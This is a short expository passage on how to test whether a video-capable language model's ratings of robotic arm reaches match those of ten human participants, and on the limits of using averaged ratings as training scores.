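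A convincing check would give people and the language model the same material to judge. The recordings from the 2017 arm study would be suitable, if they still exist. A model that can interpret video could rate the same 50 reaches, and researchers could compare its ratings with each participant's. They would also need to know how closely the participants agreed, because a model can't be expected to match ten people who disagree. They would need to look at individual reaches as well as overall agreement, because a model might match people on the many easy reaches that land on target but miss what bothers them about an awkward one.

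The ten participants differed in how generously they rated, and they may also have differed in what they liked. A language model that accurately reproduced their average rating could be a good source of scores for early training, when any user would want the hand to reach the target. But its scores could not reflect how a particular user differs from the average unless that user supplied some ratings too.
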